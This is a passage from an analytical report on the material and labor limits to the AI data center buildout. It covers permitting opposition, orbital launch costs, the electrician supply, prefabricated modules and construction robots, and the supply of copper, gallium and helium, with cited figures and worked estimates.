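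In a financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a one-year delay would drop the United States from second place to fifth among ten countries, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Longer American delays would give developers a strong reason to leave, but none of those four countries could easily absorb the whole buildout. The war with Iran has disrupted Emirati ports and, by one estimate, raised the cost of war insurance in the Gulf to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. The researchers calculate that a long war would drop the Emirates to sixth place.

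China grants permits quickly and has plenty of power, but American export controls restrict the chips it can buy, and its own factories can't yet make equally good chips in large numbers. So China fits Binder's claim that some country would allow the buildout, but it lacks the chips to take over much of it.

Data centers in orbit would avoid local opposition and could get nearly constant sunlight, but launching them could cost more than building on the ground. If the servers, solar panels and radiators for a gigawatt weighed 20,000 tonnes, launching them at $1,500 a kilogram, roughly the list price of a large rocket today, would cost $30 billion. An entire facility on the ground costs $12 billion. The launch price would have to fall below $600 a kilogram to bring launch costs under that figure, before paying for the panels and radiators. Broken servers would also be hard to repair.

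Launches need approval too. In 2025, federal regulators allowed SpaceX up to 25 launches a year of its largest rocket, Starship, from Starbase. If each carried 100 tonnes, launching a gigawatt of orbital data centers from that site would take eight years. SpaceX has other launch sites and could seek higher limits. It has plans for orbital data centers and owns the rockets, but it has also applied for an air permit to build a $24 billion data center on the ground.

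### Whether opposition grows with the buildout

Every new data center gives more people a reason to object, so approvals could become scarcer as the loop expands. The number of opposition groups has grown from 142 in 24 states to 843 in 49 since Data Center Watch's first report. In an August poll by Heatmap, 75% of Americans opposed data centers in their own communities. Building in the countryside may not help much, because a statewide poll by Ohio Northern University found little difference in attitudes between rural and urban areas.

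The evidence that opposition is growing steadily is mixed, though. The value of blocked and delayed projects fell by almost half between the first and second quarters of 2026, and the number of opposition groups barely rose. One quarter is weak evidence, and November's votes came later, but opposition may level off once most affected communities have organized.

Developers can also pay to remove some reasons for objecting. ITIF argues that data centers raise household electricity bills mainly where market rules make customers pay in advance for forecast demand, so changing those rules could prevent the increase. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy claims that its contract to supply Meta with 7 gigawatts of power will save its other customers $20 billion over 20 years. Abilene expects about $30 million a year from its data center campus, which is about 0.4% of the yearly cost of a gigawatt.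 A developer could offer ten times as much and raise its costs by less than 4%. Money is less likely to persuade people who dislike AI itself or who expect few jobs from it. Oracle representatives promised 1,000 long-term jobs in Abilene, but the Texas Tribune put the number needed to run the campus at about 100.

*Faster, Please!* says that opposition may make data centers slower and more expensive to build, but is very unlikely to stop the buildout while investors still expect good returns. This fits the record so far, since delays and relocations have been more common than permanent refusals. But the data centers that opened in 2026 got their approvals before most of the moratoria existed. If data centers take two years to open after approval, the refusals of 2026 will mainly reduce the capacity that opens in 2028. By then, an industry that doubled every year would need approvals for four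 times as much new capacity a year as in 2026.

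## Construction trades, factory-built modules and robots

Once a developer has its approvals, several thousand people have to build the campus. Electricians and pipefitters matter most, because they install the power and cooling systems that distinguish a data center from a warehouse. Training them takes years, so when the buildout grows quickly, developers have to hire them away from other employers, move their work into factories or automate it.

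### Hours per megawatt

*The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) has the most detailed estimate of the work involved. It puts the mechanical and electrical fit-out, which fills an empty building with power and cooling equipment, at about 12,000 worker-hours per megawatt. Fitting out a 50-megawatt hall therefore takes about 600,000 worker-hours, with about 300 workers on site at the peak.

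Figures from OpenAI's Abilene site are similar. ENR's *Project Team Pushes Limits on Abilene Data Center Job* reports that by May 2025 crews had worked about 2.75 million hours on the first two buildings, which together can power 200 megawatts of servers. That is 13,750 hours per megawatt across all trades, and some work remained.

CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* assumes less labor, about five person-years (10,000 hours) per megawatt, and has electricians doing only 18% of the work, while Bontigui and colleagues put their share at 30–40%. The higher share is more believable because CSIS took its mix of trades from federal data on companies that put up commercial buildings, and those companies usually hire other firms to do the wiring. *The DATA CENTER Surge*, from the electricians' union IBEW, says that 45–70% of a construction budget goes to the electrical subcontractor,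 but that money also buys equipment, so it doesn't measure electricians' share of the work.

A reasonable working figure is 15,000 hours per megawatt, with electricians doing 35% of them, or about 5,250.

Crews have grown along with the sites. DataBank, a developer, used to have peak crews of 750 workers, but its campus in Red Oak, Texas, was expected to need 4,000–5,000 by early 2026 (Tolomia 2026, *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag*). Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana had nearly 4,000 workers in early 2026, according to BIC Magazine's *Grid Wars*. In Abilene, the builders expected a peak of nearly 5,000, but Bontigui and colleagues say it passed 9,000. On-site wages there are therefore better estimated at 6% of project cost than at the earlier 3%.

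Older rules of thumb now underestimate how many construction workers are needed. The economics consultancy Chmura cites a workforce study that gives 0.7–2.0 workers per megawatt at the peak. Abilene, at 1.2 gigawatts, had about 7.5 workers per megawatt. Faster construction explains part of the gap, because finishing the same work in half the time takes twice the crew.

### How many electricians the buildout uses

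Americans held about 821,000 electrician jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Suppose the United States adds 10 gigawatts of AI data centers in a year, a third of what the whole world had at the end of 2025. At 5,250 hours per megawatt and 2,000 hours a year for each worker,

10,000 MW × 5,250 hours ÷ 2,000 hours ≈ 26,000 electricians

That is 3.2% of the electrician workforce. The data center capacity added each year could double five times before it required every electrician in the country. Using CSIS's figure of 1,800 electrician-hours per megawatt, the share is 1.1%, which leaves room for six and a half doublings.

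Power plants need electricians too. CSIS assumes six person-years for each megawatt of generation, or 60,000 workers for 10 gigawatts. If a fifth of them are electricians, the buildout's total rises to 38,000, or 4.7% of the electrician workforce, and it could double 4.4 times before it employed every electrician. The limit would come sooner in practice, because hospitals, factories and homes would pay a great deal to keep some electricians. If they kept half, the buildout could double 3.4 times. At one doubling a year from 2026, it would run short of electricians around 2030.

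Local shortages have come much sooner. Texas has about 71,000 electricians, according to TechSpot's *AI data centers are delaying Texas housing projects by hiring away electricians*. If a quarter of the 10 gigawatts were in Texas, data centers there would need 6,600 electricians, or 9% of the state's total. Bontigui and colleagues expect a national shortage of electricians to begin in 2027 and be worst in states such as Texas and Ohio. Their forecast doesn't account for the labor saved by prefabrication.

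In smaller places, a single project can need more workers than the area has. The electricians' union branch in Monroe, Louisiana, had 500 members when Meta announced its Hyperion data center, and its business manager had to find another 1,000 or 2,000 electricians while still serving the schools and hospitals that had kept his members busy. The union, IBEW, says several branches each have a single project that needs two to four times their membership.

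Workers will travel long distances to build data centers. Rosendin, the main electrical contractor in Abilene, hired from as far away as California and Maine and told ENR in 2025 that it had no trouble filling its crew. But two-thirds of planned data centers are in rural areas, compared with 13% of existing ones, according to a Pew analysis in EC&M's *The Rural Data Center Revolution*. Contractors there may have to provide housing and meals as well as higher pay.

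### Why the workforce grows slowly

Most electricians learn through a four- or five-year apprenticeship, with about 2,000 hours of paid work a year, and most states require them to pass a test and hold a license. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of electricians to grow by only 75,900 between 2025 and 2035, or about 7,600 a year. Doubling the example's 10 gigawatts of yearly additions would take 26,000 more electricians. The trade will have about 72,700 openings a year, mostly to replace people who retire or change occupation. One electrician in three is between 50 and 70 years old, according to TechSpot.

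Apprentices do useful work from their first year, so a long apprenticeship delays their contribution less than it seems to. If each qualified worker trained two others, as in the earlier example, the workforce would triple in four years. The official forecast of 9% growth in ten years is far lower, mainly for economic reasons. CSIS reports that an electrician with data center experience may earn $80,000–120,000 in the field but often only $50,000–70,000 as an instructor. Apprentices in expensive cities may not earn enough to live on, and many drop out.

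Unions also remember earlier booms. In the 1980s, IBEW's branch in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, had 90% of the local market when construction of a nuclear plant began. It sent hundreds of members there and brought in nearly 1,000 nonunion workers, but never made them full members. Other customers couldn't get electricians. When the job ended, nonunion contractors hired the workers the union had trained, and the branch's share eventually fell to 3%. In IBEW's article, the branch's current manager tells this story to warn against neglecting ordinary customers for data centers. Turbine makers and ASML's suppliers have similar reasons for caution.

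AI companies are now paying for faster training. Meta offers a four-week course, which unions compare unfavorably with a four-year apprenticeship, according to Business Report's *The AI data center boom is sparking fierce competition for skilled labor*. Four weeks isn't enough to train a licensed electrician, but it may be enough to train someone to bolt together cable trays under supervision. Such courses help most if builders can divide the work into many simple jobs and a few difficult ones, as a factory does.

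### What data centers pay

Construction workers earned up to 30% more for data center work in late 2025 (Paoli, *Construction workers are earning up to 30% more*, 2025). In September 2026, the hiring platform Skillit put the premium at about 32% (Scripps News, *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch*). The job site Indeed found that data centers paid 42% more per hour for installation and maintenance jobs (PYMNTS, *Data Center Gold Rush Sparks Big Paydays for Electricians*, 2026). These figures cover different jobs, so they don't prove that the premium rose between 2025 and 2026.

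The pay gap is wider near the largest sites. An Abilene electrical contractor told The Texas Tribune that he could pay about $20 an hour, while data centers could offer $35 plus overtime and living expenses. In late November he said that data centers paid at least three times what he could, and that one company had lost 42 workers in a day. The threefold figure probably includes long hours of overtime. The Chinese site IT之家 relayed his account from CNBC in *美国 AI 巨头争抢熟练建筑工，有电气公司一天被挖走 42 人* ("US AI giants compete for skilled builders, and one electrical firm loses 42 people in a day").

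Data center construction is delaying other builders' projects. Homes around Abilene take up to two months longer to finish. In a 2026 survey of American construction firms, 58% said data centers had increased competition for workers, though contractors also blamed immigration enforcement for labor shortages.

Higher wages have therefore drawn workers to data centers, mainly from other projects. On-site wages are a small part of AI companies' costs, so these companies are still at the early stage where outbidding other employers for workers is cheap.

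### Why construction productivity has stagnated

By most measures, American construction workers produce no more per hour than they did around 1970, while factory workers produce several times as much. Economists disagree about how much of the gap is due to measurement problems, but construction has some clear disadvantages.

Most buildings are one-off designs, so a crew that has learned to build one efficiently has to learn again on the next. Factory owners can bolt a machine to the floor and use it for ten years, but builders must bring every machine to a new site, often in mud or rain. Dozens of subcontractors divide the work, and a plumber has little reason to spend money on something that saves an electrician time. Each state or city also has its own building code and inspectors, who may reject a method accepted elsewhere.

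A repeated data center design removes most of the first problem. Each of the eight Abilene buildings has four identical halls around a central utility hall. Engineers limited the outer walls of the first two buildings to four types of panel. Crews put up 15–20 panels a day and enclosed each building in less than eight weeks. Inside, each crew repeated the same job in a second hall, with one crew moving from the first hall to the third and another from the second to the fourth.

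The contractors also reduced the second kind of waste, conflict between subcontractors. The three main firms designed the campus together and agreed to share decisions. They told ENR that this cut a potential 154-day delay over an equipment change to 28 days. But about 90 smaller subcontractors still worked under them.

Construction was fast, though these accounts come from the builders. Repetition did less to reduce the demand for labor, since the peak crew was almost twice the builders' forecast. They also aimed to energize the whole campus in mid-2026, but the last two buildings came online around November. Repeating a design doesn't change the weather or ground conditions, and a company that builds in several states still deals with different inspectors in each one.

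### A power module from factory to hookup

Construction work moves from site to site, and prefabrication addresses this by bringing as much of the work as possible indoors. The simplest version is a skid, a set of equipment mounted on an open steel frame. A skid enclosed with walls and a roof is called a module. Bontigui and colleagues describe how builders make and install modules.

Engineers first design the electrical system of the whole site, because the size of each breaker and cable depends on everything between it and the utility's line. This usually takes several engineers more than two months, though new software can reduce it to hours of computing and one engineer's review. They then freeze the design, because a late change to a module can add about eight weeks. On an ordinary site, they could still move a cable tray during construction.

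The factory starts each module with a steel base and adds the switchgear, the backup batteries and the electronics that keep power steady when the supply fails. It also installs cooling, fire protection and the metal bars that carry current to the data hall. Workers inspect the module at each station and run it at its rated load once it is finished.

Factory-built modules can be hard to truck to the site. One 500-kilowatt Schneider power module weighs 50,000 pounds, slightly more than a standard truck can carry without a special permit. The permit is cheap, but if a load is wider than about 16 feet, each state on the route may take one to three weeks to check its bridges. A gigawatt of capacity would require 2,000 modules of this size, or eight every working day for a year.

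At the site, a crane lifts the module onto a foundation that another crew has already poured. Electricians anchor it, connect it to the incoming power and the data hall, and test it again, because vibration on the road can loosen parts. Cooling equipment is installed in much the same way. One factory-built unit that circulates coolant for 2 megawatts of servers arrives with its pipes and leak detectors in place, and the crew connects two coolant loops and a power cable.

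### How much prefabrication saves

Vendors advertise large time savings. Vertiv claims that one of its products is up to 85% faster to install, and Schneider claims 60% for its power and cooling modules. Each figure covers only part of the building. Bontigui and colleagues estimated much smaller time savings for a complete 50-megawatt hall, though the labor savings were still large.

| | Built on site | Fully modular | Reduction |
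|---|---|---|---|
| Fit-out hours on site, per megawatt | 12,000 | 4,500 | 63% |
| Licensed electricians' hours on site | | | 85% |
| Groundbreaking to ready for servers | 18–24 months | 12–18 months | 36% |
| Construction cost per megawatt | $14.6 million | $13.5 million | 8% |

These are calculations for a typical project, not measurements from finished buildings. The time saving also falls to about 30% when the baseline is current practice, which already includes some factory-assembled equipment.

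The saving in electricians' time matters most for growth. If every new data center needed 85% less of it on site, the same electricians could build 6.7 times as much, which would add 2.7 doublings to the five calculated above. Builders can make this gain only once, and it will arrive gradually. Bontigui and colleagues expect modular methods to account for just over 30% of operating capacity by the end of 2028. If half of new capacity were fully modular, new capacity would need 43% less electricians' time on average, which would add 0.8 of a doubling.

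Prefabrication moves much of the work to factories instead of eliminating it. Factory workers still have to wire the module, but they work near their homes and repeat the same job, so a factory can train each person for just a few tasks. Factory wages, at $33 an hour, are almost the same as basic construction wages, at $34, but overtime and site premiums raise the effective cost of an electrician on site to roughly $63 an hour.

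Moving work from building sites to factories also moves some of the delays there. Vertiv's modular products already have lead times of more than 12 months, and large suppliers are turning away smaller customers. The factories need the same scarce switchgear and transformers as other buyers. The developer QTS keeps about 7 million square feet of warehouse space in Kansas so that it can buy such equipment before it has a building to put it in.

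Amazon's Project Houdini shows how hard it is to check claimed savings. The company builds sections of server rooms, called modules, in factories, which reportedly cuts their installation from about 15 weeks to two or three. Bontigui and colleagues say this can save more than 50,000 electrician-hours per module. Shopifreaks' *Amazon’s internal Project Houdini aims to cut data center construction* (2026), relaying internal documents obtained by Business Insider, gives up to 50,000 hours per data center. The per-data-center figure is more plausible because, at 5,250 hours per megawatt, 50,000 hours would cover all the electrical work for more than 9 megawatts, far too much for one module that fits on a trailer.

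Shorter construction times also speed up growth only modestly. In the delay equation from earlier, a loop that produces 80% of its own size each year doubles every 1.8 years if construction takes 22 months, and every 1.5 years if prefabrication cuts that to 14 months. Growth speeds up this much only if the building would otherwise be finished after the servers and grid power are ready.

### What stays on site, and what has gone wrong

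Crews still have to level the ground, bury pipes and cables, and pour foundations, which takes four to six months. Meta avoided most of the next stage, erecting the building, at its Prometheus campus in Ohio by using tents with aluminum frames. Nine months after the announcement, satellite images showed eight tents standing, but a tent still needs power and cooling equipment before servers can run in it.

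The other large job is commissioning, which means testing every system alone and then all of them together. It takes three to eight months, and Bontigui and colleagues report that operators call it the biggest gap in modular construction. The factory can test a module, but the full system must be tested on site, because only the site has the utility line, the generators and all the batteries. The slowest part is often checking that each of thousands of sensors and switches has the right name and sends the right signal to the central control system. In the final test, engineers cut the power, stop pumps and start the building from a complete blackout to see whether the backups work.

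Builders can save some time by testing early modules while later ones are still arriving. Some projects that claim to take six to nine months also shorten commissioning by skipping tests, which partly accounts for their speed but leaves the operator to find faults when the servers are running.

The evidence on quality is mixed. Modular factories are supposed to pass more than 95% of their inspection points first time, compared with 60–70% on a building site. But operators and contractors told Bontigui and colleagues that modular equipment has had reliability problems and hasn't performed as promised. If a crew has to open and rewire a module on site, most of the saving is lost.

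Other industries have had expensive failures with modular construction. Katerra, a California company that tried to build apartments from factory-made parts, raised about $2 billion and went bankrupt in 2021. Westinghouse designed its reactors in Georgia and South Carolina to use large factory-built modules, but a Louisiana factory delivered many of them late or with defects. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017, and the owners of the South Carolina project abandoned it after spending billions.

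Katerra needed a steady flow of similar buildings to pay for its factories and never got one. Data center builders have that flow for now, and their customers care far more about speed than apartment developers do. But a factory that serves one industry would lose most of its orders if that industry stopped expanding. The nuclear example shows the risk of making complicated modules before workers and inspectors have learned how. Modules for the next generation of data centers will also be new, because they will use 800-volt direct current, for which engineers don't yet have mature standard designs.

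### Robots on the building site

Robots have made the most progress in tasks that are repetitive and need little force or judgment. The table roughly summarizes the situation in late 2026.

| Task | Machines | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Earthmoving | Satellite guidance for blades and buckets in routine use, driverless excavators in trials and limited commercial use | Drive most machines and deal with buried pipes or unexpected rock |
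| Marking positions on floors | Robots on sale, including models from Dusty Robotics and HP | Set up the robot and correct the drawings |
| Drilling ceilings | Robots on sale, including Hilti's Jaibot | Move the robot between areas and fit the hangers |
| Installing solar panels | Robots such as AES's Maximo in early commercial use at large solar farms | Wire the panels and handle uneven ground |
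| Pulling cable | Powered winches in routine use | Thread the rope, feed the cable and protect it at bends |
| Terminating cable | Powered hand tools, with no robot in general use | Strip, crimp, bolt, label and test each end |
| Commissioning | Software that runs tests and records results | Find and repair faults |

The available speed figures come mostly from the robots' makers. When HP launched its floor-marking robot in 2022, it said the machine could do the job up to ten times as fast. AES said in 2024 that its Maximo robot could install solar panels in half the usual time. Neither figure is much help in estimating the time saved on a whole project. If marking and drilling took 10% of the labor hours on a site and robots eliminated all of them, total hours would fall by 10%, which would raise output per hour by only 0.15 of a doubling.

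Solar installation may matter more, because slow solar construction was one of the limits on powering data centers without the grid. Robots that doubled the speed of placing panels would help, but crews would still have to drive the posts, dig the trenches and connect the cables.

Cable work is the most important gap in what robots can do when building data centers. A thick power cable is heavy, springs back when bent and shifts when touched. To terminate one, a worker has to strip the insulation without nicking the metal, attach a lug and tighten the bolt to a set torque, often inside a crowded cabinet. A bad connection can overheat months later. Car factories have the money and repetition to justify robots, but people still assemble most of their wiring by hand.

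Some of the savings from prefabrication and robots also overlap, so using both will save less than the sum of their separate savings. A factory can drill, mount and mark parts far more easily than a mobile robot can on a half-finished floor, and moving those jobs to the factory leaves less for a site robot to do. In the longer run, prefabrication may make robots more useful, because a robot that couldn't cope with a muddy site might manage the same wiring job at a fixed workstation.

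### How many humanoid robots there could be

Most buildings are designed for people who climb ladders, walk narrow aisles and use hand tools, so a humanoid robot could in principle take over many trades at once. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that manufacturers could plausibly make 5–15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand rose very sharply. It also gave doubling times of 10–16 months for more mature kinds of robots.

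An output of 5 million humanoid robots in 2030 is hard to reconcile with a doubling time of 10–16 months. Manufacturers shipped roughly 10,000 in 2025, so at that rate they would make about 130,000–640,000 in 2030. Reaching 5 million would require nine doublings in five years, or one about every seven months.

Even the lower number would be enough for data centers if the robots could do the work. Building ten gigawatts at 15,000 hours per megawatt takes 75,000 person-years. If a robot working nearly nonstop replaced four people, as in the calculations of a fully automated economy, about 19,000 robots would be enough. The robots' skill is therefore a much tighter limit than their number. Robots in 2026 can fold laundry, but they are still far from being able to terminate a high-voltage cable.

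Robots' skills could also improve suddenly. A model that learned to terminate cables on one robot could be copied to all the others within days, whereas each apprentice has to learn separately. The slow training of electricians strongly constrains the buildout over the next few years, but it is a poor guide to what happens once robots can do the job at all.

### Whether the law would let machines do it

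Licensing rules generally apply to people and contracting firms. A robot that drills a hole under an electrician's supervision probably counts as a tool, like a powered winch. The rules are less clear if one electrician supervises fifty robots that make live connections. Many states already limit how many apprentices one qualified electrician may oversee, and licensing boards or legislatures would have to decide whether similar limits should apply to robots. Unions and safety officials would have reasons to want strict limits.

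States can change such rules quickly when they want more workers. Texas, for example, has made it easier for electricians from Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas to transfer their licenses, according to TechSpot. Letting machines do the work would be a much bigger step than accepting another state's test, but a state that wanted data centers could start by allowing it in new buildings that have no homes and aren't open to the public.

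Factory work already faces fewer of these obstacles. Many states let an approved agency check a module's design and manufacture, so a local inspector needs to check only the foundation and connections. Amazon's Houdini is similar, with separate approvals for the design and the finished unit. One design review can then cover hundreds of identical modules, and a factory robot could do the wiring as long as the product passed inspection.

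Someone must still inspect each site and accept responsibility for switching it on. A city with three electrical inspectors can't approve ten times as many buildings just because robots have finished them. AI could check photographs and test records in advance, and larger campuses could hire approved private inspectors where the law allows it. The work before inspection is harder to speed up. Crews must prepare the ground, join the modules and find out why the backup power didn't start. Until machines can do those jobs, prefabrication will let each electrician build several times as much, but the number of electricians will still limit construction.

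## Copper, gallium, helium and other materials

Much of what electricians install in a data center is copper. Like aluminum and steel, copper is a bulk metal. It is abundant and many countries mine it, but a new mine takes many years to open. The AI industry spends very little in total on minor materials such as gallium, germanium, rare earths, high-purity quartz and helium, but most of the supply comes from a few countries, or even a single town.

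### Copper per megawatt

S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026) estimates that a data center for training AI contains 39 tonnes of copper per megawatt. In China the figure is 47, because operators there install more backup equipment. Only 2–7 tonnes per megawatt are in the servers, and most of the rest is in cables, transformers and cooling equipment.

The power plants and lines that supply data centers also need copper. S&P Global expects them to take 1.0 million tonnes in 2040, when it expects developers to add 36 gigawatts of data centers of all kinds. That is about 28 tonnes per megawatt, or 67 tonnes including the data center itself. Half of the 28 tonnes is for wind and solar power, so a site that burned gas would probably need less.

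Copper cost $11,500 a tonne in December 2025. At that price, the copper inside a one-gigawatt data center costs about $450 million, or 1.2% of the $38 billion total. If the price tripled, the data center would cost 2.4% more.

### The forecast shortage

S&P Global estimates that data centers used 1.1 million of the 28 million tonnes of copper the world consumed in 2025, or about 4%. Morgan Stanley forecasts only 740,000 tonnes for 2026, or 2.1% of demand, according to SMM's *AI Data Centers as a "Super Engine" for 2026 Copper Demand* (2026). Much of the gap may be copper used to supply data centers with power. The 20 gigawatts of data centers that S&P counts for 2025 would contain about 780,000 tonnes at 39 tonnes per megawatt, which suggests that the other 300,000 or so went into power plants and lines.

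S&P expects world copper demand to reach 42 million tonnes in 2040. It projects 22 million tonnes from mines and 10 million from recycling, which leaves a gap of 10 million. Mining companies including BHP, Rio Tinto and Freeport-McMoRan helped pay for the study, along with Google, and miners benefit when governments worry about a shortage. The gap is better read as a forecast of high prices, because the price would rise until lower demand or more supply closed it.

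Goldman Sachs was less worried about the next few years. In December 2025 it forecast a modest copper surplus for 2026 and no major shortage until 2029, according to Stocktwits' *Global Copper Demand Set To Soar 50% By 2040*.

AI contributes little to the copper shortage that S&P projects. Data centers account for 1.4 million of the 14 million tonnes of extra demand by 2040, less than air conditioners, electric cars and power grids together. But S&P assumes that developers will add at most 30 gigawatts of data center capacity a year through 2030. If data centers' copper use doubled every year from its 2025 level, it would reach 18 million tonnes in 2029 and exceed the world's supply in 2030.

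Other limits would probably stop that growth earlier. S&P Global projects that copper output will rise to 33 million tonnes in 2030 and then decline. The extra 5 million tonnes would be enough for about 75 gigawatts of data centers a year, including their power supply, whereas the lithography estimates above allow about 46 gigawatts of AI chips in 2028. AI companies would have to outbid other users for the copper, but they could easily do so because it makes up only 1.2% of their costs.

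### Seventeen years to open a mine

Copper mines take an average of 17 years from discovery to first production, according to S&P Global's data on 214 mines discovered since 1983 that have opened or have an expected opening date. Exploration, studies and litigation take 12.2 years, reaching a decision to build takes another 2.6, and construction takes 2.3. The average understates the wait because it leaves out stalled projects with no opening date.

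These figures don't separate permitting from the rest of the 12.2 years. S&P's outline of the American process suggests that it takes roughly seven to ten years from submitting a plan to receiving a permit. Some of the remaining time has nothing to do with government, since a company may wait for the price of copper to rise before developing a deposit. Permitting's share is probably growing, though. Mines that opened in the late 2000s took 13 years on average, and those that opened in the early 2020s took 18, an increase that S&P says is widely attributed to added environmental and permitting requirements.

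A mine can also lose its permission to operate after it opens. A United Nations survey found the Cobre Panamá deposit in 1968, and production began in 2019. In November 2023, after large protests, Panama's Supreme Court struck down the mine's contract, and the owner, First Quantum, which had invested $11 billion, stopped work. The mine had been producing about 350,000 tonnes of copper a year, enough for 9 gigawatts of AI data centers. It was still closed when S&P published its study in January 2026.

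Higher prices encourage new copper mines, but slowly, because a mine opens on average about 17 years after the deposit is discovered. S&P calculates that about 60% of planned projects would earn an adequate return at the 2025 average price of $9,500 a tonne. The record prices of early 2026 should make more of them worthwhile, and companies can enlarge existing mines faster than they can open new ones.

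### More copper without new mines

Scrap already supplies about 4 million tonnes of copper a year, and S&P expects 6 million in 2030. Higher prices make it worth collecting and sorting more old wire. But most copper ever mined is still in use in buildings and machines, and their owners won't tear out working cables unless the price is extremely high.

Aluminum can replace copper in many uses. It conducts electricity about 61% as well, so an aluminum cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines are already aluminum. The metal makes up about 8% of the earth's crust, and the main constraint on producing it is electricity, at roughly 15 megawatt-hours per tonne. Replacing all 28,000 tonnes of copper in the power supply of a one-gigawatt data center would take about 14,000 tonnes of aluminum. Smelting that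 much would take about 210,000 megawatt-hours, which the data center would use in about nine days at full power.

S&P Global says copper has few substitutes inside the data center because thick aluminum cables would block airflow and copper carries heat away better. Fiber-optic links between racks could save 4–5 tonnes of copper per megawatt. Copper is such a small part of the cost that data center owners have little reason to try more difficult substitutions.

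Other buyers are more likely than AI companies to switch away from copper. S&P expects substitution mainly in air conditioners, transformers, vehicles and buildings, where copper is a larger part of the price. AI companies can therefore keep using copper while air-conditioner makers switch to aluminum as the price rises. This works as long as data centers use only a few percent of the world's copper supply, but it would stop working if their use doubled four or five times.

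Steel is less of a problem than copper. Iron ore is plentiful, and even the poorest ore that companies mine contains about half as much iron as the richest, so they can expand production without turning to much poorer deposits.

### Why minor materials are different

Most gallium is a byproduct of turning bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminum. Germanium comes mostly from zinc processing, and helium from natural gas. A zinc company won't open a mine just to get a little more germanium, so the supply of a byproduct can stay almost fixed even when its price doubles.

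Rare earths pose a related problem because they occur together in fixed proportions. Magnets for motors that run hot need dysprosium, which comes mainly from southern China and Myanmar. In his work on an automated economy, Binder expects that making five to ten times as many magnets would mean mining 50–100 tonnes of rare earths for each tonne of dysprosium, and stockpiling or discarding the surplus. The common type of magnet made without rare earths stores about a tenth as much magnetic energy as rare-earth magnets.

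Chip suppliers melt silicon in crucibles made from high-purity quartz, which comes largely from the town of Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene flooded the area in September 2024 and stopped the mines, but the largest producer was shipping again about two weeks later, before most customers could have run through their stocks. The episode was too short to show what a long closure would do.

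### China's controls on gallium and germanium

China produces about 98% of the world's new gallium. In August 2023 it began requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium, after the United States restricted its access to advanced chips. In December 2024 it banned exports of both metals to the United States. It suspended the ban in November 2025 for about a year, but kept the license requirement.

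The price of gallium outside China roughly doubled between mid-2023 and the end of 2024, but the buildout kept growing rapidly. AI processors are made of silicon and need very little gallium. Gallium matters more for some lasers and power electronics, while germanium goes into optical fiber. World output of new gallium is only about 760 tonnes a year, so buyers can afford large stockpiles and traders can send the metal through third countries.

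Gallium was therefore an easy test. A stricter ban on a material that chip factories use every day could do more damage, and China has come close to imposing one. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies, even outside China, would need its approval to use Chinese rare earths to make advanced chips. It suspended the rule a month later under a trade truce with the United States. Such a control works like a permit, because a buyer who is refused can't get the material by paying the same seller more. It also gives other countries a reason to build their own plants, which takes years.

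### Helium and the Strait of Hormuz

Chip factories use helium to cool wafers, find leaks in vacuum chambers and carry reactive gases, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. Neon could do some of the cooling, but it might cost 10,000 times as much, according to a physicist quoted in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

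Qatar produced a third of the world's helium in 2025, 63 million of 190 million cubic meters. Around the start of March 2026, Iranian strikes shut down its Ras Laffan gas complex, and the war closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which Qatar ships nearly all its helium. Qatar said the damage would reduce its yearly exports by 14% and could take up to five years to repair, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*. That reduction is about 5% of world supply. The strait's closure caused the rest of the loss, so most of that supply could return once ships can pass.

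The main Asian chipmaking countries were badly exposed. South Korea had bought nearly 65% of its helium from Qatar the year before (Jacobs, *Drone strikes halt a third of the world's helium supply*). Taiwan had bought nearly 88% of its rare gases from Qatar, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*).

Helium spot prices more than doubled within weeks. The American supplier Airgas told one customer to expect at most half its usual helium and a surcharge of $13.50 per hundred cubic feet. Japan's largest industrial gas company raised its helium prices by over 30% on average from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026). These increases hurt hospitals and laboratories far more than chipmakers. Applied to a full year of the world's helium supply, the Airgas surcharge would have totaled about $900 million,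 less than 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-center revenue.

Chipmakers drew on their stocks and found new suppliers. The US supplied under 4% of Taiwan's helium and other inert gases in 2025, but nearly 60% in the first half of 2026 (UDN, *晶片製造少不了 供應卻吃緊 美能源部將氦氣列關鍵材料清單* ["Essential for making chips but in short supply: US Energy Department lists helium as a critical material"]). Moving the gas was difficult at first because about 200 special containers were stranded in the strait (Small, 2026, *A Helium Shortage Is About to Hit the Chip Industry*). Governments made the shortage worse by protecting their own users. China temporarily banned helium exports (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*), and Russia imposed temporary controls in April (La Nación, *US designates helium as a critical material, citing its importance for semiconductors*).

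There is no sign that chip output fell. SK Hynix said there was almost no chance that the shortage would affect it, and TSMC expected no significant short-term impact. Companies have a reason to reassure customers, but worldwide DRAM shipments rose slightly in the year to the third quarter, even though most DRAM makers' factories are in or near the affected countries. In November, Marketplace quoted a chemist who had heard of no plant closures, though one American chipmaker said a supplier was limiting deliveries.

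The shortage has lasted much longer than the weeks first forecast. It was still affecting a range of industries in mid-October, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. The United States has plenty of helium underground, but limited refining capacity and slow permits hold back production, according to dpa-AFX's *US Energy Dept. Designates Helium As Critical Material* (2026). The US government sold its federal helium reserve in 2024.

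Chipmakers could outbid other users because they started with a minority of the supply. Suppose they used a quarter of the world's helium before the war and kept using the same amount after a third of the supply disappeared. Everyone else would have had to cut back by 44%, and chipmakers would then be using 37.5% of what was left. Their use could grow to only about 2.7 times that amount before it took all the remaining supply. Recycling helium inside factories would allow more growth, and chip factories can't expand that much before 2030 anyway. But the same disruption would be much harder to absorb in an industry several times the size.

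### Poorer ores in an automated economy

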